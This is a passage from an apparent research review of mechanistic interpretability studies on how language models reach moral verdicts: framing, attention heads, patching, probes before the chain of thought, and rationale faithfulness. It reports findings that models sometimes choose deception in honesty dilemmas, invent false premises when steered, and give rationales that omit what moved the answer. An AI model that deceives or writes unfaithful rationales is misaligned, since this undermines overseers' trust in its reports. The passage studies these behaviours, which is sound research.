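In the tuned model, the last token already carries much of what will decide the answer before this peak, just before layer 20 (about 0.6 of the depth), when the cosine is still close to zero. This is in the same range as the depths in the 14-model study. The researchers copied the token's hidden state at this point from one framing into a run on the other. Among the 83 dilemmas whose scores differed by at least 2 logits, copying from the condemning into the sympathetic run recovered 89% of the difference, and copying in the opposite direction recovered 52%.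 Among the 65 dilemmas with a difference of at least 4 logits, the figures were 79% and 23%, so the result for the opposite direction depends heavily on which dilemmas are included.

Later layers then turn this information into a preference for "Yes" or "No". The researchers tested this by removing directions from the hidden state and measuring how much the shift shrank:

| Direction removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
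|---|---|---|---|
| δ_judge alone | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| Four framing directions, excluding any part along δ_judge | 82% | 82% | 52% |
| Four random directions (largest of 20 attempts) | 23% | 5% | 29% |

At layer 20, removing the judgment direction had no more effect than removing random directions, but by layer 28 it eliminated most of the shift. The framing directions became less important over the same layers. The researchers derived the framing directions from these dilemmas and don't report testing them on new ones, so the 82% may be too high.

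A large cosine doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the formula ignores how long δ_frame is and what later layers do with it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a cosine of 0.25 but shifted by only 3.60 logits. *Shingeki no Features* contains a more direct objection, which is that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference between the framings' scores. The average may leave out much of what matters in individual dilemmas, which would also explain why removing four directions had such a large effect.

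The researchers also replaced "Yes" and "No" with other words and concluded that the framing affects evaluation in general. The highest cosine was 0.17 for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", 0.09 for "right" and "wrong", and 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified". It was 0.03 to 0.05 for unrelated pairs such as "north" and "south". The evidence for some of the evaluative words is therefore weak.

### Ten heads that carry 59% of the shift

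To find the heads responsible for the shift, the researchers measured how much more strongly each head's output at the last token pushed towards "Yes" on the sympathetic texts than on the condemning ones. The strongest heads were in layers 23 and 24, just before the peak of the cosine. Mean-ablating the top ten reduced the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04 logits. Ablating ten random heads with the same distribution over the layers raised it by only 0.23 on average. Another ten heads pushed in the opposite direction, and ablating them raised the shift to 14.65.

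Removing the ten located heads in the 14-model study cost a median of only 23% of the preference. This doesn't mean that the verdict in Gemma-3-4B is more than twice as localised, because the two experiments measured different things:

| | *Decoded but Unused* | Liga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the ablation reduces | Difference between two tellings of one event | Difference between a better and a worse act |
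| Answer | "Yes" against "No", in logits | 14 positive against 14 negative words, in probabilities |
| How the researchers chose the heads | Direct push towards "Yes" | Effect of patching, larger on moral than on descriptive pairs |
| Prompts used for the test | The same as for choosing the heads | New pairs |
| Tokens at which they ablated the heads | The last one | All except the first |
| Models | One tuned model | Median of 14 base and tuned models |

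How the researchers chose the heads probably matters most. Heads that push strongly and directly towards "Yes" act at the end of the process. Removing them blocks information that many earlier components may have produced, so ten heads could carry 59% of the shift even if hundreds of components contributed to it before layer 23. The located heads, by contrast, work mainly through later components, and ablating them only at the last token, as in the Gemma experiment, caused a median loss of just 7%.

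The 59% is also a share of the shift between framings, not of the whole verdict. Gemma-3-4B leans towards "No" even on the abstract texts, with an average score of −8. Anything that pushes the scores for both framings equally towards "No" cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so ablating these ten heads reveals little about the source of that general tendency.

### Did the base model answer the question?

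Konrad and colleagues conclude that framing has no causal effect on the base model's judgment, which assumes that the base model was making one. After a story and a question, a base model may predict a line break, another question or more of the story. "Yes" and "No" would then both be unlikely, and the difference between their logits might have nothing to do with whether an action was justified.

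The paper doesn't report how much probability the base model gave to the two words, whether the prompts used a chat format, or whether the model scored clearly good actions differently from clearly bad ones. If it gave a rescue and a massacre the same score, the fact that the framing didn't change its scores would show only that it wasn't answering the question.

Other base models do give moral verdicts with a suitable prompt. Liga and colleagues asked 14 models, half of them base models, whether something was good or bad, using pairs in which one version was better than the other. The typical model put 41 to 52% of its probability on the study's 28 answer words, depending on the kind of pair, and favoured the better version in 97 to 100% of pairs. On pairs of ETHICS scenarios, even the weakest model scored the acceptable one higher 73% of the time.

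These results make it unlikely that base models in general hold morally relevant information without using it. They don't refute the narrower claim about framing, because the pairs differ in the act itself rather than in how it is framed, and the models tested did not include Gemma-3-4B. A base model might rate mocking a child as worse than comforting one, yet rate the act the same whether or not a narrator sympathises with it.

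A fairer test would end each text with a phrase like "What he did was morally", or begin it with a few answered yes-or-no questions. If the base model's answers then distinguished clearly wrong acts from clearly acceptable ones but still didn't change with the framing, the researchers' interpretation would be convincing. The current experiment supports the weaker conclusion that framing affects the tuned model's answers to yes-or-no questions.

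### Harmful side effects before and after tuning

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, even if in both cases the person who caused it knew it would happen and didn't care. This is called the Knobe effect, after Joshua Knobe, who described it in 2003. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether language models show it. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths.

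The researchers used 40 scenarios with harmful side effects and 40 with beneficial ones, and collected 283 ratings of each scenario from every model. The size of the effect is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones:

| Model | Effect before tuning | Effect after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
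| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier experiment with 22 people and 20 of the same scenarios, the effect was 3.15. Instruction tuning leaves Llama and Mistral well below this human level and takes the largest Gemma model far above it.

The effect grew in all six models, which is broader evidence than the single pair of Gemma-3-4B models provides. But these base models may not have been answering the question either. Their average ratings were between 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of side effect, and a model that ignored the scenario when giving ratings would also show almost no effect. The experiment didn't include an easy control question, such as whether Bill knew about the danger, to show whether the base models could use the scale.

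### Why patching a layer doesn't show that the bias is stored there

To find the layers responsible for the Knobe effect, Raimondi and colleagues first compared the average hidden states for harmful and beneficial scenarios. In the tuned models these differed most in the middle and late layers, while the base models showed little difference at any layer. To test whether those layers matter, they ran each tuned model's base version on the scenario up to layer l, then passed its hidden state to layer l+1 of the tuned model, which produced the rating. They repeated this for every layer l and measured how much of the Knobe effect remained.

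Patching the best layer reduced the effect from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers concluded that patching one critical layer is enough to eliminate the bias, and that the bias is localised in a small set of middle to late layers.

But patching at layer l replaces much more than that layer. The base model's hidden state contains the results of all its layers up to l, so the tuned versions of those layers no longer influence the answer at all:

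patched model at l = base layers 1 to l, followed by tuned layers l+1 to L

If l is the last layer, the patched model is almost entirely the base model, so its Knobe effect will probably be small wherever the bias came from. Two invented models each have four layers and a Knobe effect of 1.6. Tuning added 0.4 to the effect at every layer of the first model and all 1.6 at layer 2 of the second.

| Patch at layer | Remaining effect, bias spread evenly | Remaining effect, bias only in layer 2 |
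|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The lowest remaining effect is zero in both models, so the two can't be distinguished by their minimums. They could differ only in how the effect declines, and even a sudden drop might have another cause, because the tuned layers may not work properly with hidden states from a different model. A more direct test would replace only the weights of layer l and keep the tuned versions of all the others. If the bias then disappeared, tuning's changes to that layer would at least be necessary for it.

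Konrad and colleagues report that in Gemma-3-4B, patching the hidden state just before layer 20 recovered 52% or 89% of the difference between the framings, depending on the direction of the patch. Patching the hidden state just after that layer recovered 57% or 92%, so nearly everything this second patch transferred came from earlier layers.

The lowest values in the Knobe study have a second problem. The unpatched base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had effects of 0.24 and 0.51, so a patched model that behaved like its base model should have kept an effect of about that size. A patched model would also have an effect of about zero if it gave nearly the same rating to every scenario. The average ratings after patching would help to rule this out, but the paper reports only the differences.

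The researchers checked that patching doesn't damage the models in general. On four standard benchmarks, the patched models' average accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the tuned models'. In Mistral-7B, however, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, close to the base model's 43%. Accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU rose from 53% to 59%, the base model's score. These changes would be expected if the patch had replaced much of the tuned model with the base model, and they don't fit well with the claim that it removes only the bias.

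### A moral model with two layers

Researchers can search for the responsible neurons more thoroughly in a very small model. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer with 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The model takes counts rather than text as input, with one count per side for each of 23 types of character, such as doctors, criminals or cats. Its output is the probability of choosing one of the sides. With two layers of two attention heads each, it predicted people's choices in 77% of the scenarios held out for testing.

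The researchers inferred from the model's choices how much weight it gives each type of character, and labelled every scenario by which side had the greater total weight. They then trained a mask to select neurons in the second feed-forward layer whose output separates the two labels. The mask selected 45 of the 256 neurons, and a simple classifier could recover the label from the output of those 45 neurons 95% of the time.

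Removing those neurons reduced the agreement between the model's choices and the labels from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always choosing the most common label would give 77.7% agreement, so the ablation removed about 8% of the model's margin over this baseline. Removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect, so the selected neurons matter, but they account for much less of the choice than the 95% suggests. The rest of the network evidently produces most of the same preference without them.

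Goel and colleagues also found that attention in the first of the two layers was more closely related to the model's bias against criminals, and attention in the second to its preference for humans over animals. Their measure was the variation in attention multiplied by the strength of its correlation with the biased choices. They did not alter the attention, so this part of the study doesn't show what causes the biases.

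We can't infer from the model in which layers a language model forms a verdict. The model had no general pretraining or instruction tuning, and it receives the characters, their numbers and their sides already separated, whereas a language model has to work them out from words. But the results suggest that size alone doesn't explain why ablations in language models have such modest effects. Even with two layers and an input designed for the task, a sparse set of neurons that encodes the choice almost perfectly plays only a small part in producing it.

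### Why the heads look similar before and after tuning

Tuning makes a large difference to moral answers, but Liga and colleagues found surprisingly little change in which heads produce them. They define a model's profile as the list of every head's average share of the total effect on moral pairs. The profiles of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 on the original pairs. On the new pairs, they correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven model families and sizes, and at 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B. When they split the pairs in half, a single model's profiles from the two halves correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, which leaves little room for a higher correlation between base and tuned versions.

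Behaviour can change a lot despite these correlations, because shares don't measure the size of an effect. Suppose four heads have shares of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 before tuning and 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 afterwards. The profiles correlate at 0.98, and would even if tuning had made every effect a hundred times larger. After tuning, the total effect on the original moral pairs fell by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B and 46% in Qwen2.5-3B, but rose by 20% in Qwen2.5-14B.

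Individual heads also changed in ways the correlations don't show. On the new pairs, the base model's top head stayed in the tuned model's top ten in only four of seven cases, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell to 74th. Liga and colleagues had predicted that it would stay in the top ten in every case. When they located ten heads separately in the base and tuned versions, the two sets shared eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B and six in Qwen2.5-14B, but only two to five in the smaller models.

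The prompts also matter. Pretraining already prepares a model to complete "is morally", so the base models have a preference to trace. Tuning should matter least here, because the prompts have no chat formatting. The other two studies required a yes-or-no answer or a number, and it's unclear whether their base models were answering at all.

The simplest explanation that fits all three studies is that pretraining produces most of the components that evaluate an act, and tuning changes how strongly they affect particular kinds of answer. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* also supports this explanation, with evidence from 13 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers found a small set of directions that influence the models' endorsement of moral views, and they could already recover this set in base models. The set changed during supervised fine-tuning,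 when a model learns from example answers, but not during the later stage, when it learns from preferences between answers.

None of these studies compares the heads' profiles on a task that only the tuned model can do, because the comparison requires a preference in both versions. One could address this by giving both versions of Gemma-3-4B the same dilemmas as sentences to complete, and also asking the tuned version the yes-or-no question. If the same heads mattered in all three cases, tuning would mainly have connected an existing evaluation to a new form of answer. If different heads mattered for the yes-or-no question, the high correlations would apply only to sentence completion.

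## Whether the verdict is settled before the rationale is written

In most of the experiments so far, the model gave its verdict straight away. When a model writes a chain of thought first, dozens or hundreds of tokens come between the question and the verdict. The hidden state just before the chain of thought depends only on the prompt. If that state already determines the verdict, the chain of thought can't have produced it, although it may still include the considerations that did.

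To test whether a model settles its verdict before writing its rationale, researchers train a probe to predict the model's final answer from its hidden state at the last token before the chain of thought. They then steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether the answer changes.

### Predicting the verdict from the prompt

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used this method on five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, across four tasks. In the one moral task, Social Chemistry, the model judges whether an action such as "Keeping things clean" or "telling on people" is appropriate. In the other three, it judges whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a few stated facts, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended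 with "Let's think step by step:". The answers "yes" and "no" appeared as options A and B in random order, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

For each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the final colon over the training questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", and did the same for "no":

w = average hidden state before "yes" − average hidden state before "no"

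The score of a new question is the cosine between its hidden state and w. If w is (2, 0), a question with state (1, 1) scores 0.71 and one with state (−1, 2) scores −0.45, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to end in "yes". The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Social Chemistry: AUC | Accuracy without / with chain of thought | Logical deduction: AUC | Accuracy without / with chain of thought |
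|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.996 | 78.6% / 81.2% | 0.688 | 62.4% / 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 89.8% / 88.6% | 0.878 | 65.4% / 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.993 | 85.8% / 85.4% | 0.707 | 64.2% / 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.998 | 88.0% / 86.6% | 0.690 | 72.4% / 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.998 | 87.0% / 86.4% | 0.778 | 78.4% / 88.6% |

On Social Chemistry, the probe ranked the questions almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning. The reasoning also made little difference to how often the verdicts matched the dataset's labels, lowering accuracy slightly in four models and raising it by 2.6 percentage points in the fifth.

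Answers on logical deduction are much harder to predict in advance, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work them out during the chain of thought. This explains the contrast between the two tasks, but it doesn't fit the differences between models on logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from its reasoning, more than any other model, yet its answers were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict. A model that is bad at a task may answer partly at random, and no probe can predict a random answer. A low AUC therefore doesn't prove that a model worked out its answer during the chain of thought.

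### Deleting and corrupting the chain of thought

Cox and colleagues also tested whether the models needed their written chain of thought to reach their answers. For each model and task, they took 50 responses with correct answers and replaced the chain of thought with "...", followed by "So the best answer is:". In another version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5 edited the chain of thought as lightly as possible so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

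| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answers that changed when the reasoning was deleted | Answers that changed when it was corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

(The ranges cover the five models.)

Deleting the reasoning changed at most one of the 50 moral verdicts in any model. With samples this small, even finding no changes is compatible with a true rate of change of about 6%. The test also left out verdicts that disagreed with the dataset's labels, and those verdicts may have been less firm.

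A model that keeps its answer after its chain of thought is deleted may not have settled on that answer before writing the chain of thought. Qwen2.5-3B kept all 50 of its logical deduction answers, although the probe could barely predict them (an AUC of 0.690). The model can still see the prompt when it reaches "So the best answer is:", so it can work out the answer then. Deletion therefore tests whether the model needs the chain of thought, while the probe tests what its hidden state contains before the chain of thought begins.

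The anachronism results show that an answer can also be predictable in advance without being final. Probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and few depended on having the reasoning, but a misleading chain of thought changed more than half of the answers in every model.

Moral verdicts were more resistant to corrupted reasoning, which overturned 10 to 18% of them in four models and 38% in Qwen2.5-3B. Some of this resistance may come from the task. A false date for the telephone's invention can settle whether a sentence is anachronistic, but a slightly altered remark about telling on people rarely determines a moral verdict.

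### Steering along the probe's direction

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models along it at every token after the prompt, towards either "yes" or "no". They used questions the model had originally answered correctly and increased the steering strength in steps of 2 up to 20. For comparison, they steered with equal strength in random directions at right angles to w.

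For every model and task, steering along w changed more answers than steering in random directions did. Random steering also changed many answers, levelling off at around 50%, as one would expect if a strong push in any direction eventually reduces the model to guessing between two options. The difference between w and random directions was clearest in the largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, because random pushes affected them less. At high strengths, many responses no longer contained a readable answer, and the researchers had to stop most of the runs early.

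These results show that the direction affects the answer, but not that the answer was settled at the colon. The push continued through the whole response, so it could have acted directly on the tokens where the model gave its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final answer. They also note that in some steered responses the model invented false premises to defend the new answer, which a push on the last few tokens alone wouldn't explain.

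The same experiment gave much weaker results in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The AUC was considerably lower than in the five other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering along w changed hardly any more answers than random steering. The researchers suggest that reasoning models do most of the computation that determines their answers within the chain of thought. However, steering also failed on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9, so the probe can predict this model's answers even when they don't depend much on the probe's direction.

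### A decision or an impression of the act

The probe may reach its near-perfect AUC on Social Chemistry by detecting the model's representation of how bad the described act is, rather than a decision about what to answer. A model could represent "telling on people" as mildly bad as soon as it had processed the phrase, whatever the question was. Most verdicts on such short phrases follow from that representation, so a probe for it would also predict the verdicts.

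The words associated with the probe's direction, w, support this reading. Cox and colleagues calculated which words w makes more or less likely when the model converts it directly into word scores. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the "no" end made "unacceptable", "prohibited" and "inappropriate" more likely, and the "yes" end made "flourishing" and "cheered" more likely. These words express evaluations of conduct, and in this respect w resembles the shared evaluative direction that Liga and colleagues found with sentence completions.

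The probe tracks the model's own evaluation, not just the dataset's labels. With a chain of thought, the models' verdicts matched those labels 81 to 89% of the time, so a probe that detected only the labels would have predicted the verdicts with an AUC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 (assuming similar numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts), well below the actual 0.99.

The disagreement is partly about words. Cox and colleagues don't claim that the models store anything like "my answer is A". They think the probes detect general concepts, such as being implausible or unacceptable, and that one can call such a concept the model's answer if it is enough to infer what the model will say. But an impression can be revised and a decision is supposed to be final, so the two make different predictions in at least four kinds of experiment:

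- **Ask something else about the act.** If the prompt asks how many words the description contains, the model has no moral verdict to give. A probe that still separates good acts from bad ones is detecting an impression.
- **Use cases where reasoning changes the verdict.** Some acts get one verdict when the model answers at once and another after a chain of thought. A probe for a decision should predict the later verdict, and a probe for an impression should predict the immediate one. Social Chemistry can't settle this, because its verdicts so rarely change.
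- **Run the same prompt many times.** The hidden state at the colon is identical in every run. If 12 of 20 runs end in "acceptable" and 8 in "wrong", the prompt alone didn't settle the verdict, however well a probe predicts the average.
- **Steer only before the rationale.** If a push confined to the prompt's last token changes the verdict, the state at that token influences what follows. This would be better evidence for an early commitment than a push that lasts until the answer, though changing an impression could have the same effect.

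### When a probe detects the next word

A probe for the final answer, if applied inside the chain of thought, could also pick up which option the model is about to mention. Suppose a rationale about a dilemma has reached the words "On the other hand, option". The hidden state must now contain the information needed to write "B", even if the model will eventually choose A. A probe that relied on this information would look successful whenever the next option mentioned was also the model's final choice.

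Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two signals. They used a synthetic task, DecisionDepth, in which a model follows a chain of rules to find the right one of several candidates. In rationales that mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, they took the hidden state just before the wrong name. They trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer, and compared how far each exceeded chance:

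gap = (accuracy for next name − chance) − (accuracy for final answer − chance)

| Model | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 70 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 58 points |

At these positions, the hidden state contained a lot of information about the next name but almost none about the final answer that the probe could use. The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

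In an exploratory experiment, the researchers also replaced the hidden state before one name with the state from before another. The model then wrote the other name next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when they used a state from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, about as often as with no replacement. So the signal that a probe detects before a name can control what the model writes next with little effect on its final answer.

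The result depends on the setting. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU exam questions, a probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, and a probe for the next option letter by only 23. Before the reasoning had mentioned any letter, the final-answer probe already beat its baseline by 40 points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't simply detecting the correct answer. Han and colleagues can't explain the reversal, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed at once. They tried a matched comparison, but it failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

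The objection applies most to earlier studies that look for the moment of decision within the rationale. Han and colleagues discuss three from 2026. They report that Boppana and colleagues decoded final answers early in the reasoning on easy exam questions, that Xu and colleagues found precise answers become readable only one or two steps before the end, and that Scalena and colleagues found a sharp boundary after which the answer no longer changes. Nobody has tested whether the next-word signal explains any of these findings, so they may all be correct.

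This objection applies less to the probes in the Social Chemistry experiment, because the models don't write their answers until many tokens after the colon. It would still apply if the models usually began their reasoning with an evaluation. To check, one could train a second probe to predict the first evaluative word of the rationale, then compare the two probes on responses where that word and the verdict disagree.

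Han and colleagues also looked for the final answer before the rationale and didn't find it. Their probes were 17.8% accurate on DecisionDepth, where chance was 18.0%, and 26.6% accurate on MMLU, where chance was 25%. The probes could detect an artificial answer signal the researchers had added to the hidden state, but they could have missed an answer that the model represents in some other way.

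### Early decisions about using tools

Two studies of non-moral choices reach opposite conclusions about reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how a model chooses between calling an external tool and answering without one. For example, if a user asks it to play a song and the only available tool sets the volume, the model should not call the tool. The researchers tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks.

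A probe predicted the eventual choice before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. Prediction got worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

Steering towards or away from a tool call changed many choices. The table gives the share of 100 test cases that changed at the strongest setting:

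| Model | When2Call: call prevented | When2Call: call induced | BFCL: call prevented | BFCL: call induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices. This control is more convincing than the one in the Social Chemistry experiment, where random directions also changed many answers.

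Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models encode a choice before they deliberate. But the table also contains evidence that the reasoning contributes to the choice. In Qwen3-4B, the same push changed up to 2.7 times as many choices when the model reasoned first. This is hard to explain if the reasoning only justified a choice already fixed. A likely explanation is that the push affects each step of the reasoning and the effects accumulate.

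The probe may also achieve its high AUC simply by detecting whether the prompt offers a suitable tool. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and the BFCL test combines one dataset in which the tools fit the request with another in which they don't. This is the tool-calling version of the objection that a moral probe detects how bad an act looks. A classifier trained on the prompt text alone would show how much can be predicted without the model's hidden states, but the study doesn't report one.

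### Late decisions about speaking up

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did include this comparison. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning, had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. One reason to speak would be that the group had accepted a wrong deadline.

A probe on the model's hidden state before it began reasoning predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the prompt reached 0.631, so the hidden state added little. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

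The jump itself is weak evidence of when the model decided, because the decision token comes immediately after the reasoning. As in DecisionDepth, a probe at that position should succeed whatever happened earlier. For the same reason, the AUC of 0.997 at the prompt is unsurprising in a version of the model fine-tuned to give its decision without reasoning. The evidence for a late decision is the low AUC up to the three-quarter mark, but it comes from only 196 examples, and a different kind of probe might have scored higher.

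Before the reasoning began, a probe of the hidden state could identify which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, with 51% accuracy (guessing would give 20%). By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 34%. A model's hidden state can therefore contain information about the kind of case before any decision is readable from it. The dispute over moral verdicts concerns this same distinction between information about the case and a decision.

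Mendi and Bent also show why cutting off the reasoning can be misleading. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke up at 99% of the points where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with all of it. The content therefore had a modest influence, even though the probe couldn't yet detect a decision at the halfway point.

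The main test used short reconstructed conversations. On complete conversations, the hidden state before the reasoning did predict the decision somewhat better than the text alone. How early a decision seems to form therefore depends on the prompts, even with one model and one task.

### Reasoning that changes a moral choice

The best evidence that reasoning can affect moral choices comes from dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) uses some dilemmas written for the study and others adapted from an existing dataset. In one of the new dilemmas, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis. You can correct the mistake and lose a raise, which ranges from $1,000 to $100,000, or accept the praise. The model recommended one of the two options immediately, after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or after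 reasoning with no set length.

The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and less often as the consequences of honesty got worse. Reasoning made models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also made Google's larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, more honest, but the amount of reasoning hardly mattered for it.

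When a model changes its choice after being asked to deliberate, the arguments in its rationale may not have caused the change. The researchers made the model choose at the start of its reasoning and again after each sentence. In dilemmas where the immediate and reasoned choices differed, the request to deliberate was often enough to change the choice before the model had written anything. Models also typically reached their final choice long before they stopped writing.

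Yuan and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash predict Gemma 3 27B's choice from its reasoning, after removing the part that revealed the decision. Gemini was right for 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception. They treat 53% as chance level and conclude that the reasoning text doesn't reliably predict the choice.

The text was more informative than that suggests. The sample had equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces, and the rater predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive ones but only about 3% of the honest ones. A rater that ignored the text would have predicted deception equally often for both. When the rater predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time. Many deceptive choices follow reasoning that looks balanced or leans towards honesty, but others are easy to predict from the reasoning.

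Yuan and colleagues prefer the explanation that deceptive choices are less stable. These choices flipped much more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled a new chain of thought or added random noise to the hidden states. On this account, writing any long text moves the model through many states, and it tends to end up at honesty because that is the more stable answer. A test with neutral filler, like the one for group conversations, would help show how much of the shift depends on the reasoning's content.

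In the experiment with new chains of thought, each dilemma's prompt, and hence the hidden state before the reasoning, was the same in all five samples. A large share of the deceptive choices still changed, so the prompt hadn't settled them. Honest choices rarely changed, which could mean that they were made before the reasoning or that almost any reasoning leads to the same choice.

### Easy cases, hard cases and reasoning models

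How confident a model is before it reasons seems to matter a great deal. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this confidence from the probabilities P that a model gives to the n answer options when it answers immediately:

entropy = −(1 / log n) Σ P log P

With two options, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.08, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97. On commonsense questions, low-entropy answers usually stayed the same after the chain of thought, whether they were right or wrong, while high-entropy answers often changed. When Mistral-7B was confident, it also wrote shorter rationales that more often supported its original answer.

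A verdict that stays the same after the reasoning doesn't by itself show that the reasoning was a formality, since a model can reach an easy answer twice by independent routes. Wan and colleagues found correlations and didn't alter the models' confidence, but their results match the difference between the moral studies. On an easy case like "keeping things clean", a model will be confident immediately and its verdict hardly ever changes. Dilemmas about giving up a raise are harder, and the choice sometimes depends on which chain of thought the model happens to write.

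The type of task also matters. In the three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that Wan and colleagues tested, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 13 to 28 points on mathematical word problems, but by only 0 to 10 on questions about social situations. Judging a short description of conduct usually doesn't involve intermediate results that the model can write down and use, as a calculation does.

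Training a model to reason doesn't by itself determine how early its answers become predictable, since the same model can differ from task to task. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's choices about tools were highly predictable before its reasoning. Its Social Chemistry verdicts, however, were much less predictable than those of the smaller models. In Qwen3-8B, a probe could predict exam answers before the reasoning had mentioned any option, but it couldn't predict decisions about speaking up until the reasoning was nearly over.

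The evidence that moral verdicts are settled early comes from easy cases and from models with at most 9 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. The one reasoning model tested on the same cases gave a weaker result. None of these studies trained a probe on the model's state before the rationale in moral dilemmas where reasoning often changes the choice. The honesty dilemmas would be suitable, since they include both stable and unstable choices. If a probe could predict which choices would change after reasoning, the state before the rationale would contain more than the immediate choice. If it could predict only the immediate choice, the reasoning would be adding something that state didn't yet contain.

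## Whether the rationale names what moved the verdict

Researchers can test whether a model's rationale names what moved its verdict without looking inside the model. They change one thing in the prompt, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the rationale mentions what they changed. Suppose a model would save six old people rather than five young ones, but switches once the user expresses a preference for the young. If the rationale mentions only how many years the young have ahead of them, it leaves out the user's preference, which changed the verdict.

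The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which showed that a chain of thought can fluently justify an answer with reasons that did not produce it.

### Planting a cue in a moral choice

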